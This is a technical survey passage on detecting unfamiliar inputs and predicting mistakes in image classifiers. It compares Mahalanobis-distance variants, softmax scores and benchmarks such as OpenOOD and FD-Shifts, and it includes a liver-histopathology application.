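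Errors in the test sets can distort the results. A photograph labeled as an unfamiliar plant may also show a dog of a breed that ImageNet includes. Such images have the same effect as feature overlap. If they made up 20% of a collection, a detector that caught all the others would have an AUROC of 90% and an FPR95 of 19%. A detector that rejected those images because they came from a different camera would score better despite being worse at the intended task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the images in NINCO, a near collection for ImageNet, were inspected by hand to remove familiar objects.

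Tuning on unfamiliar images can also distort benchmark results, because an engineer may not have such images. OpenOOD supplies a validation set of them for choosing a score's settings. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) add a second term to the Mahalanobis distance and choose its weight using images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of their five ImageNet test sets. With a ResNet-50, the validation AUROC was 92.8% at the best weight, 0.05, and 89.3% at 0.2. That difference is about three times the average improvement from the extra term on the same network.

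### From early results to OpenOOD

Mahalanobis distance became popular after Lee and colleagues reported results in 2018, mostly on small images. It did not transfer easily to larger images, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that an early ImageNet study found it unstable. In 2022, Sun and colleagues published a nearest-neighbour score that does not assume the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. OpenOOD then tested many scores under the same conditions, and the best one varied by benchmark.

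The table gives AUROCs from Kim and Yoon's comparison, which follows the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. The CIFAR results are from ResNet-18 networks and are averaged over near and far images. The ImageNet results are averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9% | 78.7% | 74.8% | 84.7% |
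| Energy | 90.1% | 80.3% | 66.8% | 78.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.8% | 78.4% | 73.7% | 89.8% |
| fDBD | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.1% | 90.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1% | 66.9% | 71.2% | 86.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8% | 82.8% | 78.5% | 93.9% |

On ImageNet, distance outperformed softmax mostly on far images. On near images, softmax did better than nearest neighbours and plain Mahalanobis distance. On SSB-Hard, the harder of the two near collections, softmax scored 70.8%, and even Mahalanobis++ scored only 71.5%, with an FPR95 of 78%.

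A method's average over several networks can also hide complete failures on some of them. ASH, which removes weak activations and rescales the rest, was among the best methods on the ResNet-50, but its average AUROC on Swin-B was 23%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why dividing by length helps

The shared covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance assumes that every class varies in the same way around its centroid. Differences in the length of activation vectors break this assumption because they stretch each class along the line from the origin through its own centroid, which differs between classes. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, explain that such differences in length can dominate the fitted covariance and make the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

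Suppose class A's activations point roughly along (1, 0) and class B's along (0, 1). Their lengths average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and their sideways deviations are about a tenth of their length. Class A varies widely in the first number and little in the second, and class B does the reverse. The shared covariance matrix averages the two, so both numbers have a standard deviation of about 2.9. An unusually long but genuine class A activation at (15, 0) and an unfamiliar activation at (10, 5) are then both at a distance of 1.7 from A's centroid.

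After length normalisation, the long A is only about 0.1 from the centroid, and the unfamiliar activation about 6.5.

Müller and Hein introduced this change as Mahalanobis++ in 2025. In Kim and Yoon's ImageNet tests, it reduced the average FPR95 from 62.9% to 47.4%, while softmax averaged 66.4%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, FPR95 was 51.7% for softmax, 47.9% for the plain distance and 22.2% for Mahalanobis++. Smaller models also improved, and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had the biggest gain in AUROC, 16 points.

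### How pretraining changes the result

Janiak and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They tested twelve transformers with different pretraining, with ImageNet as the familiar data and five other collections as the unfamiliar data. The table gives the average FPR95 and the FPR95 for three of the networks.

| Network | Softmax | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
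| Average of twelve | 52.7% | 40.1% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, further trained on ImageNet-12k | 49.0% | 32.5% | 33.5% | 27.8% |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 53.7% | 47.7% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Larger ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 44.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 28.2% |

All three distance scores beat softmax on every one of the twelve networks. Length normalisation lowered FPR95 by only 1.2 points on average, compared with 15 points in Kim and Yoon's tests, and made detection worse on two networks. The plain distance already worked well on these networks, which suggests that its earlier failures were partly due to the particular representations used. Accuracy was a poor guide to which representations worked well, because networks whose accuracy differed by more than 10 points often detected unfamiliar images about equally well.

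Two measurements of the familiar activations did better. One is local dimension, the number of directions in which an activation's nearest neighbours spread out. Doubling the search radius finds about four times as many neighbours if they spread out in two directions, and about a thousand times as many if they spread out in ten. The other is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the most variable direction to the least. Networks with a lower product of the two tended to have better Mahalanobis detection.

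Janiak and colleagues then divided each activation by its length raised to a power β:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

Setting β to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between networks and test sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. To choose β without using unfamiliar images, they multiplied the two measurements at each β and picked the β where the product had its most pronounced peak or trough. This lowered the average FPR95 to 35.3%.

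The gain over Mahalanobis++ is small, and the rule is hard to interpret. If a low product were good in itself, the rule should never pick a peak. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across networks may not hold across values of β within one network.

### Which scores win as the shift grows

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied which kinds of score suit which networks and which unfamiliar images. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet. They trained the VGG-13 networks in three ways. One used the standard loss with a separate module for estimating confidence, another blended predictions with the true labels according to a learned confidence value, and the third added an option to abstain. They repeated each combination of network and training method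 with five random starting points.

The benchmark compared 22 scores, half calculated from logits or probabilities and half from activations. The settings were tuned on familiar images only. The tests for unfamiliar images left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so flagging ordinary mistakes could not improve a score's results.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how far each collection of unfamiliar images lay from the familiar images in CLIP's activation space, rather than deciding by hand which were near or far. They used four measures, two of which take the familiar classes into account, and a clustering algorithm then sorted the collections into near, mid and far. Images of house numbers were mid for the CIFAR classifiers but far for the Tiny ImageNet ones. Different versions of CLIP ordered the collections similarly on three of the four measures. They point out,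 however, that similarity in CLIP need not match what confuses a particular classifier.

#### Ranking by groups of ties

A detector can have the best average score by luck, so the researchers ranked the detectors separately in each test and used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. If they did, a second statistical test compared every pair of detectors. The top group contains the detector with the best average rank and others statistically tied with it and with one another.

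Suppose detectors A, B and C have average ranks of 2, 4 and 6, and only a difference of more than 3 is significant. A is significantly better than C, but B does not differ significantly from either. The top group is therefore A and B.

The pairwise tests were not corrected for the many comparisons made. With a correction, every top group kept all its original members but could gain others. Being in a top group is therefore good evidence that a score is competitive, but being outside it is weaker evidence that the score is not.

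| What the score had to detect | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own mistakes | GEN, softmax confidence, learned confidence | GEN, softmax confidence |
| Near images | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Mid images | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far images | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

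GEN computes a form of entropy over the most probable classes. CTM compares an activation's direction with those of the class means. The residual and reconstruction errors measure how much of an activation lies outside the directions in which familiar activations vary, and the kernel version allows for curved patterns. pNML measures how easily one could refit the output layer to give an input any label.

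On the convolutional VGG-13, simple probability scores were best at finding mistakes, while scores based on the geometry of activations did relatively better as the images became less similar to the training data. Energy and maximum logit did best on near images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call these two scores "margin-based", but adding 10 to every logit changes both without moving any decision boundary, so neither is strictly a boundary score. fDBD, which measures distance to the boundaries, did best on mid and far images, perhaps because it also divides by the distance from the training mean.

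Mahalanobis++ beat the plain distance in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the transformer comparisons, but it rarely reached a top group. In an additional ImageNet test, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, while the plain distance was best in 6%. This agrees with Kim and Yoon's ImageNet results and suggests that conclusions from small images may not hold for large ones.

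The choice of metric mattered less. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier switched to FPR95, the original winner stayed in the top group in 83% of cases, although the groups grew from 2.5 to 4.1 members on average.

They also tried removing the directions in which familiar activations vary least before calculating each score. On the VGG-13 networks, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not enough to put it in a top group. On the transformers, choosing a separate set of directions to keep for each predicted class worked better, at least for scores based on gradients or reconstruction error.

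#### Predicting the best scores from neural collapse

The classes had collapsed much further in the VGG-13 networks than in the transformers. The mismatch between centroids and output weights, where 0 means perfect alignment, averaged 0.03 to 0.13 in the VGG-13 networks and 0.85 to 1.27 in the transformers. Scores that compare activations with class means or boundaries tended to do better in collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or reconstruction error did better where collapse was weak.

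Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier described each network by eight such measurements, all taken on the training data. Networks with similar measurements had similar rankings of detectors, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the type of network and training. The relation held after they accounted for accuracy.

They then trained a simple model for each score that estimates from the eight measurements whether the score will be competitive. After fitting these models to the VGG-13 networks, they used them to pick a shortlist for ResNet-18 networks, without any unfamiliar images for those networks. A shortlist contained about eight of the 22 scores. They judged it by how far its best member fell short of the best score available, measured in AUGRC:

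| Method of choosing | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use CTM, the best fixed choice | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist based on collapse | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than with CTM alone. Much of that gain comes from having eight scores to choose from instead of one, because even a random shortlist beat CTM. The shortfall was 36% smaller than with the random shortlist for near and mid images, and 65% smaller for far ones. An engineer would still have to choose one of the eight scores without knowing which is best.

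The method has not worked beyond closely related convolutional networks. On fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, its shortlists were about as good as random ones. The evidence on collapse is also observational, so some other difference between the networks may determine which scores work.

### MahaVar: distances to all the centroids

A familiar activation is usually close to one centroid and far from all the others. Kim and Yoon found that unfamiliar activations show less of a contrast between the nearest class and the rest. MahaVar adds this contrast to Mahalanobis++:

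$$S(z)=-\min_c M_c^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\!\left[M_c^2\right].$$

The squared distances *M*² use length-normalised activations, and the variance is taken across all classes. A higher *S* means a more familiar input. With four classes, an input with squared distances of 4, 12, 12 and 12 has a variance of 12, while one with squared distances of 4, 6, 6 and 6 has a variance of 0.75. Mahalanobis++ gives both inputs the same score, but MahaVar with α = 0.1 gives the first −2.8 and the second −3.9.

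Kim and Yoon explain the contrast by neural collapse. Suppose the *C* centroids have length *R* and are evenly spread around the origin, and the activation has length 1. For ordinary squared distances, the variance then simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}_c\!\left[\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2\right]=\frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1},$$

where ρ is the share of the activation's squared length that lies in the directions spanned by the centroids. Familiar activations had a higher average ρ in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that Kim and Yoon checked among those with at least as many activation numbers as classes.

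The formula also implies that, in this ideal arrangement, the extra term cannot detect ambiguous inputs. An activation pointing midway between two centroids lies entirely within their span, so it has the same variance as a typical class member. The term works more like ViM's residual.

On ImageNet, MahaVar had an average AUROC of 88.6%, compared with 87.8% for Mahalanobis++ and 80.8% for softmax. Its FPR95 was 44.7%, compared with 47.4% for Mahalanobis++. On CIFAR-100, MahaVar had the highest AUROC in the main comparison, at 83.8%, but on CIFAR-10 nearest neighbours reached 91.8% and MahaVar 91.1%. The variance alone reached only 59.9% on ImageNet, so it is useful only as an addition to distance.

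The gain was about 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 on ViT-B. ViT-B's activations have 768 dimensions, too few to spread 1,000 class centroids evenly. Kim and Yoon also tested a ratio that has no weight α and so needs no tuning on unfamiliar images. At least on ResNet-50, it did slightly better than the tuned version, reaching 88.4% compared with 88.2%.

### Networks trained on one kind of image

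CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of picture, but a medical classifier may be trained only on images of stained tissue. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that the features identifying an image as stained tissue don't help such a network tell its classes apart, because all the classes share them. They prove that a network that keeps only the information needed for its labels discards these features completely.

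The tests on real networks used eleven datasets that each cover a single domain, such as satellite images, food or diseased leaves. A third of the classes were left out of training to serve as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain. Images from eight other datasets, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays, served as inputs from outside that domain. The table gives the average FPR95 for ten of the eleven datasets, using a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each.

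| Score | Held-out classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Softmax sometimes did worse on images that a person would reject at a glance. A satellite-image classifier accepted 41% of the held-out satellite classes but 50% of the images from other domains. In a classifier of colon tissue, softmax accepted 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of texture photographs, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 28% and 13%. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for digits, but that is the average over all eight outside datasets.)

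These results show that the activations lost only some of the information about the domain. Otherwise, Mahalanobis distance could not have rejected 84% of the outside images. Yang and colleagues say that their experiments do not prove that all the information was lost.

DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on varied images, had the opposite weakness. It easily detected images from other domains but not new classes within the same domain. Yang and colleagues therefore use it as a filter that rejects any image farther from the training data than 99% of the training images are, and they score the rest with the fine-tuned network.

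The filter did badly on photographs of rocks, the dataset left out of the averages. A few odd training images, including a marble countertop, loosened the cut-off, and FPR95 on other domains was still 52.5%. Rejecting 2% of the training images instead of 1% reduced FPR95 to 27.9%.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) connect the failure to neural collapse. In six of eight single-domain datasets, the activations varied in about as many directions as there were classes. If unfamiliar activations also stay within these directions, distance and softmax have little information to distinguish them from familiar ones. In 38 of 40 tests, however, unfamiliar activations extended farther outside these directions than familiar ones did, so some information for detecting them remained.

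To preserve more of the information that does not distinguish the classes, networks were trained to reproduce that part of DINOv2's activations. With a ResNet-50, this lowered the average FPR95 on other domains by 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 for nearest neighbours. DINOv2 is needed only during training.

### An application to liver tissue

Drug developers examine animal tissue for signs that a compound is toxic. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2 to label each pixel of mouse-liver images as healthy or as one of several known lesions. The model also had to flag tissue unlike anything it was trained on. To test this, they excluded images of single dying cells and of staining or processing faults from the training data.

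Their score is the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class only. They first used one cut-off for all classes, then a separate one for each, because some known lesions vary much more than healthy tissue. They chose the cut-offs without using any unfamiliar images. They did not test nearest neighbours, which would have needed too much memory for such large images.

| Score | Unfamiliar tissue labelled healthy | Unfamiliar tissue labelled as a known lesion | Known lesions labelled unfamiliar | Healthy tissue flagged |
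|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, separate cut-offs | 30.1% | 37.5% | 2.0% | 0.33% |
| Energy, separate cut-offs | 20.7% | 19.5% | 2.7% | 0.28% |
| Mahalanobis, one cut-off | 0.3% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 0.32% |
| Mahalanobis, separate cut-offs | 0.1% | 10.5% | 3.6% | 0.35% |

Softmax labelled almost a third of the unfamiliar tissue as healthy, while Mahalanobis distance labelled hardly any of it healthy at nearly the same rate of false alarms. Separate cut-offs made the distance much better at naming known lesions but worse at detecting that a lesion was new. Graf and colleagues accept this trade-off because known lesions are more common and a pathologist will examine the flagged area either way. Length normalisation made little difference here.

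The distance worked well even though all the images came from one domain. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of DINOv2's original features than full retraining would.

Graf and colleagues report that the system labelled only 0.16% of abnormal tissue as healthy, averaged over lesion types. This figure does not count lesions assigned to the wrong type as errors, and it covers one organ, one species and two held-out categories. Some false alarms came from liver cells with little stored sugar, which were healthy but rare in the training images, so the system was right to flag them as unusual.

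## Benchmarks on predicting a network's mistakes

A score that detects unfamiliar inputs well can be poor at predicting a network's mistakes. Some of the liver cells that Graf and colleagues' system flagged as unusual were healthy, so the label "healthy" would have been correct. Networks also misclassify some images that closely resemble their training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

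Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier of apes and bears. Suppose it processes 1,000 images, of which 900 show breeds from its training set, 70 show other breeds of ape or bear, and 30 show something else, such as a meerkat or a house number.

| Image | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar breed | 850 | 50 |
| New breed of ape or bear | 60 | 10 |
| Something else | 0 | 30 |

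A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject everything in the last two rows. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs would be 100%, but it would catch only 40 of the 90 mistakes and would also reject 60 correct answers. The error rate on the accepted images would fall from 9.0% to 5.6%. If the detector only sorts images into familiar and unfamiliar, its AUROC for predicting mistakes is 69%.

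The figure depends on what the unfamiliar images show. If all 100 showed something else, the network would be wrong about every one. The same detector would then catch 100 of 150 mistakes without flagging any correct answers, and its AUROC for mistakes would be 83%.

The detector misses the 50 mistakes on familiar breeds in both cases. Softmax confidence can catch those that lie near the boundary between apes and bears. If the network maps an image of an ape to the middle of the bear region, neither softmax confidence nor distance helps.

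### Early neighbour scores

In 2017, Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested how well their neighbour vote, a boundary score, predicts a network's mistakes. They compared it with softmax entropy on networks trained in three ways: normally, with their extra loss on distances between activations, and with adversarial training, which adds images altered slightly to raise the network's loss. The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

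| Training | Score | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Entropy | 83.3% | 80.6% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary | Neighbour vote | 78.9% | 79.8% | 91.6% |
| Extra distance loss | Entropy | 83.7% | 78.6% | 90.7% |
| Extra distance loss | Neighbour vote | 85.3% | 82.4% | 92.5% |
| Adversarial | Entropy | 85.1% | 81.6% | 91.8% |
| Adversarial | Neighbour vote | 84.3% | 86.3% | 92.5% |

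On ordinary networks, the neighbour vote never beat entropy. It did so on all three datasets with the distance loss, but on only two with adversarial training. If both the training and the score could be chosen freely, using the neighbour vote would have added 4.7 points on STL-10, but only 0.7 on house numbers and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. The classifiers were also weak by later standards, with 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

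The same condition applied to detecting unfamiliar images with these scores. In both tests, entropy was slightly better than the neighbour vote on ordinarily trained networks, and the neighbour vote outperformed it only after one of the other kinds of training.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall got their best results on CIFAR-100 by using one network to classify the images and a second, trained with the distance loss, to supply the activation space for finding neighbours. The AUROC was 87.6% when the first network had ordinary training, compared with 84.4% for the entropy of two ordinary networks. They did not investigate why. One possibility is that the second network helps because it may not share the first one's mistakes.

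#### Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced Trust Score, a ratio of distances to training examples. They sorted test inputs by score, then measured the classifier's accuracy on the highest-scoring inputs and its error rate on the lowest-scoring ones. On five small tabular datasets, Trust Score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or a logistic regression.

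The advantage shrank on harder image tasks. On MNIST, a house-number dataset and CIFAR-10, Trust Score offered little or no improvement over softmax confidence, and Jiang and colleagues describe their CIFAR-100 findings as "essentially a negative result". Changing the layer made little difference.

They had also noticed that the advantage on a small digit dataset shrank as the network became more accurate. Accuracy cannot explain the failure on CIFAR-100, though, because that network was only 70% accurate and left plenty of mistakes to find. The number of directions in which activations vary is a more likely reason. Before calculating a score, Trust Score discards isolated training examples to find the dense part of each class. Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the error in locating that part, and one term of the limit shrinks as

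$$n^{-1/(2d)},$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* the number of directions in which the data vary. To halve this term, one needs 16 times as much data if *d* is 2, and about a trillion times as much if *d* is 20. The actual error can be much smaller than the limit, but the guarantee says almost nothing about data that vary in many directions.

According to the theorem about the Trust Score itself, a very low score means that the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier, under assumptions about how the classes are separated. But even the best possible classifier gets half of its answers wrong on digits that people label as 1 and 7 equally often. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that the score can identify unreasonable decisions, but not every wrong one.

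#### Surprise adequacy

Labelling test images takes time, so software testers want to start with the ones a network probably gets wrong. They can rank the images by surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual an image's activations are, on the assumption that a network makes more mistakes on unusual inputs.

In the five-point example, a tester following this ranking would label the unfamiliar S, R and T before the ambiguous Q. Softmax confidence would put Q and T first and R last. As in the table of apes and bears, the collection of images determines which order uncovers more mistakes. If most of the unusual images still belong to known classes, a tester who labels unfamiliar images first may spend much of the effort confirming right answers. Softmax also needs no stored training activations.

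### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, in which a score does well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, wherever the input comes from. They used six image datasets and several kinds of test:

- ordinary test images;
- corrupted images, with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths;
- sub-class shifts, such as new breeds of a known animal, where the right answer is still one of the known classes;
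- new classes, either close to the training classes or from a completely different setting.

For the tests with new classes, the study excluded misclassified images from familiar classes. It compared 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance was the only distance score, and it was tested only on the transformer. The table gives some of the transformer's AURCs, multiplied by 1,000; lower values are better.

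| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new sub-classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| House numbers mixed with digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
| House numbers mixed with CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
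| Tissue images | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 62.5 | 95.1 |

Softmax confidence had the lower AURC in all twelve tests that contained only known classes. An unusual example of a known class lies far from the training data, but the network often classifies it correctly. Mahalanobis distance did better in most tests with new classes, and the gap was widest for new sub-classes, which correspond to the second row of the ape and bear table.

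The AURCs in different rows are not comparable, because they depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If *f* is the share of familiar images, a score that ranks all of them above all the unfamiliar ones still has an AURC of

$$(1-f)+f\ln f .$$

The standard house-number test set has 26,032 images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. If the benchmark used all of them, a perfect uncertainty measure for the CIFAR-100 classifier would have an AURC of about 389 with house numbers and 169 with CIFAR-10. Softmax's AURCs of 456 and 238 would then be about equally far from perfect.

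#### Rounding and other reasons for caution

The comparison on the transformer depends on numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding affected the softmax confidence of 82% of its CIFAR-10 predictions, and the resulting ties damaged the ranking. Softmax's AURC was 3.48 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.48 for Mahalanobis distance. At the default 32-bit precision, distance would therefore have seemed the better predictor of mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic for the benchmark and point out that earlier comparisons on transformers may have underrated softmax.

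Some of the gaps may also come from the trained networks rather than the scores. In the analysis of rounding, softmax has a 64-bit AURC of 1.01 on the ordinary tissue images and 177 on a set of wildlife photographs, compared with 0.09 and 86 in the other set of results. The two sets evidently come from different training runs. The higher softmax values are close to those of Mahalanobis distance, 1.23 and 188. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of ImageNet animals and objects, the two sets agree and softmax is clearly ahead.

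Tissue images were also an exception among the convolutional networks. ConfidNet, which trains an additional module to estimate the probability of the correct class, reduced AURC from softmax's 10.1 to 5.0. On images from other hospitals, its relative advantage was much smaller, at 132 to softmax's 143. Another learned score, from a method called Deep Gamblers, had an AURC of 4.1 on the ordinary images but 218 on those from other hospitals. A hospital that chose a score by testing it on its own images could therefore pick one that does worse than softmax elsewhere.

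ConfidNet's results on CIFAR-100 illustrate why Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC to AUROC. ConfidNet separated right answers from wrong ones better than softmax probabilities averaged over repeated runs with dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged softmax had the better (lower) AURC, 67.0 compared with 72.7.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they tested beats softmax across a realistic range of failures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier later compared 22 scores and also found that simple probability scores were best at detecting mistakes.

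### Distances between softmax outputs

*Explorations of the Softmax Space*, from 2025, also uses distance to identify doubtful answers, but measures it between softmax outputs rather than activations. The centroid of a class is the average softmax output of its correctly classified training images. The cut-off is the distance from each centroid to the nearest wrong prediction, and the method answers "not known" for anything farther away.

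This cut-off accepts no mistakes in the data used to set it, but it may still accept mistakes in new data. A single confident mistake can also make it too strict. If the network misclassified one digit with 99.9% confidence, the cut-off for that class falls to about 0.001, and the method rejects almost every correct answer with lower confidence.

The distance is also hardly more than softmax confidence on another scale. On MNIST, the centroids were between 1.37 and 1.40 apart, close to the maximum of √2, so each one lies near the point where its class has a probability of 1. The distance from the output *p* to that point, for the predicted class *m*, is

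$$d=\sqrt{(1-p_m)^2+\sum_{k\neq m}p_k^2}.$$

With two classes, this distance is √2 times the probability of the other class. With ten classes, an answer with 90% confidence has a distance between 0.105 and 0.141, depending on how the other 10% is spread. Ranking answers by distance can therefore give a slightly different order from ranking them by softmax confidence. For instance, an answer with 87% confidence and the rest spread evenly has a distance of 0.137, which is less than the 0.141 for an answer with 90% confidence and the other 10% in one class.

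The method cannot use information that the output layer has discarded, such as the third number that separates S from P in the five-point example.

### Separating kinds of uncertainty on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether any method gives separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity, each responding only to its own kind of uncertainty. They compared 18 methods on ImageNet and 19 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they started each method from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and repeated the training with five random seeds.

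Mucsányi and colleagues tested the scores separately for each kind of uncertainty. For ambiguity, they correlated the scores with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. For unfamiliarity, they tested how well the scores separated ordinary images from mildly corrupted ones. They also measured how well the scores predicted mistakes.

| Task | Most methods | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
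| Detecting mildly corrupted images | Results varied widely | Best |
| Matching human disagreement | Rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 | No correlation |
| Predicting mistakes | AUROC within 1.4 points of an ordinary network | Could not tell right answers from wrong ones |

Mahalanobis distance was therefore the best detector of unfamiliar images but useless for predicting mistakes. This is partly because the corruption reduced accuracy by 27%, from 78.5%, so the network still classified more than half of the corrupted images correctly. A score that flags every corrupted image will then flag more correct classifications than mistakes.

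The first result is weaker evidence for distance than it seems, because the Mahalanobis method had trained on exactly this strength of corruption and its advantage disappeared at the next strength. DDU, which also measures density in activation space, was the worst at detecting corrupted images, with an AUROC of 67.5%.

Two methods that predict a whole distribution over class probabilities were considerably better than the rest at predicting mistakes, but their classifiers were less accurate. The two methods lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues measured accuracy on the answers left after rejecting the least certain ones, because the classifiers' extra mistakes offset the better detection.

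#### Two scores that measure the same thing

Many methods split the entropy of an averaged prediction into average entropy, meant to measure ambiguity, and disagreement, meant to measure unfamiliarity. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the split, and as high as 0.99 for some. Jaeger and colleagues had seen a similar problem, in that disagreement predicted failures on shifted images no better than average entropy did.

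Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few training images similar to its ambiguous ones, so the ambiguous images tend to be somewhat unfamiliar too. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

The softmax score of an ordinary network and Mahalanobis distance correlated at only 0.15, so Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using them together, much as DDU combines entropy and density. Each score also did well at one of the two tasks, at least on the corruption the Mahalanobis method had trained on. This matters because a low correlation alone is not enough to justify the pairing, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with softmax.

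Results on small images were a poor guide to results on ImageNet. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the correlation between the rankings on the two datasets was 0.5 or less. As corruption increased on ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy fell below 25%, but most scores still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the scores got worse as the classifier did.

### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

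Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not solve these problems. A distance score measures whether an activation is unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the network is uncertain about the label. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

Their simplest example is a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate, but it gave dogs nearly the same activations as cats because its task didn't require telling them apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

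To test how well the activations of larger networks could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from both. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with the largest network, a version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set of new classes. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible.

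Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the linear classifier, mainly because it also counts directions that don't help separate the two groups. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

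Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is unsure which one to name. Softmax scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Adding softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance helped some networks detect pictures of textures but gave no clear advantage on other datasets.

#### Why a perfect density is not enough

A density fitted to familiar inputs might seem to avoid the problem, but whether an input is unfamiliar depends on a ratio,

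$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})},$$

and a density of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones that follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. The exact density of the familiar inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 86%. A badly wrong model, which puts the centre of the familiar inputs far below zero, simply ranks larger numbers as more unfamiliar and reaches 92%.

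Real activations gave a similar result. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance of a ResNet-50's activations with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did, the model of the activations fit the familiar data less well but detected unfamiliar images better.

They make a related argument about ensembles and similar methods. With unlimited training data, all the networks in an ensemble would agree, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

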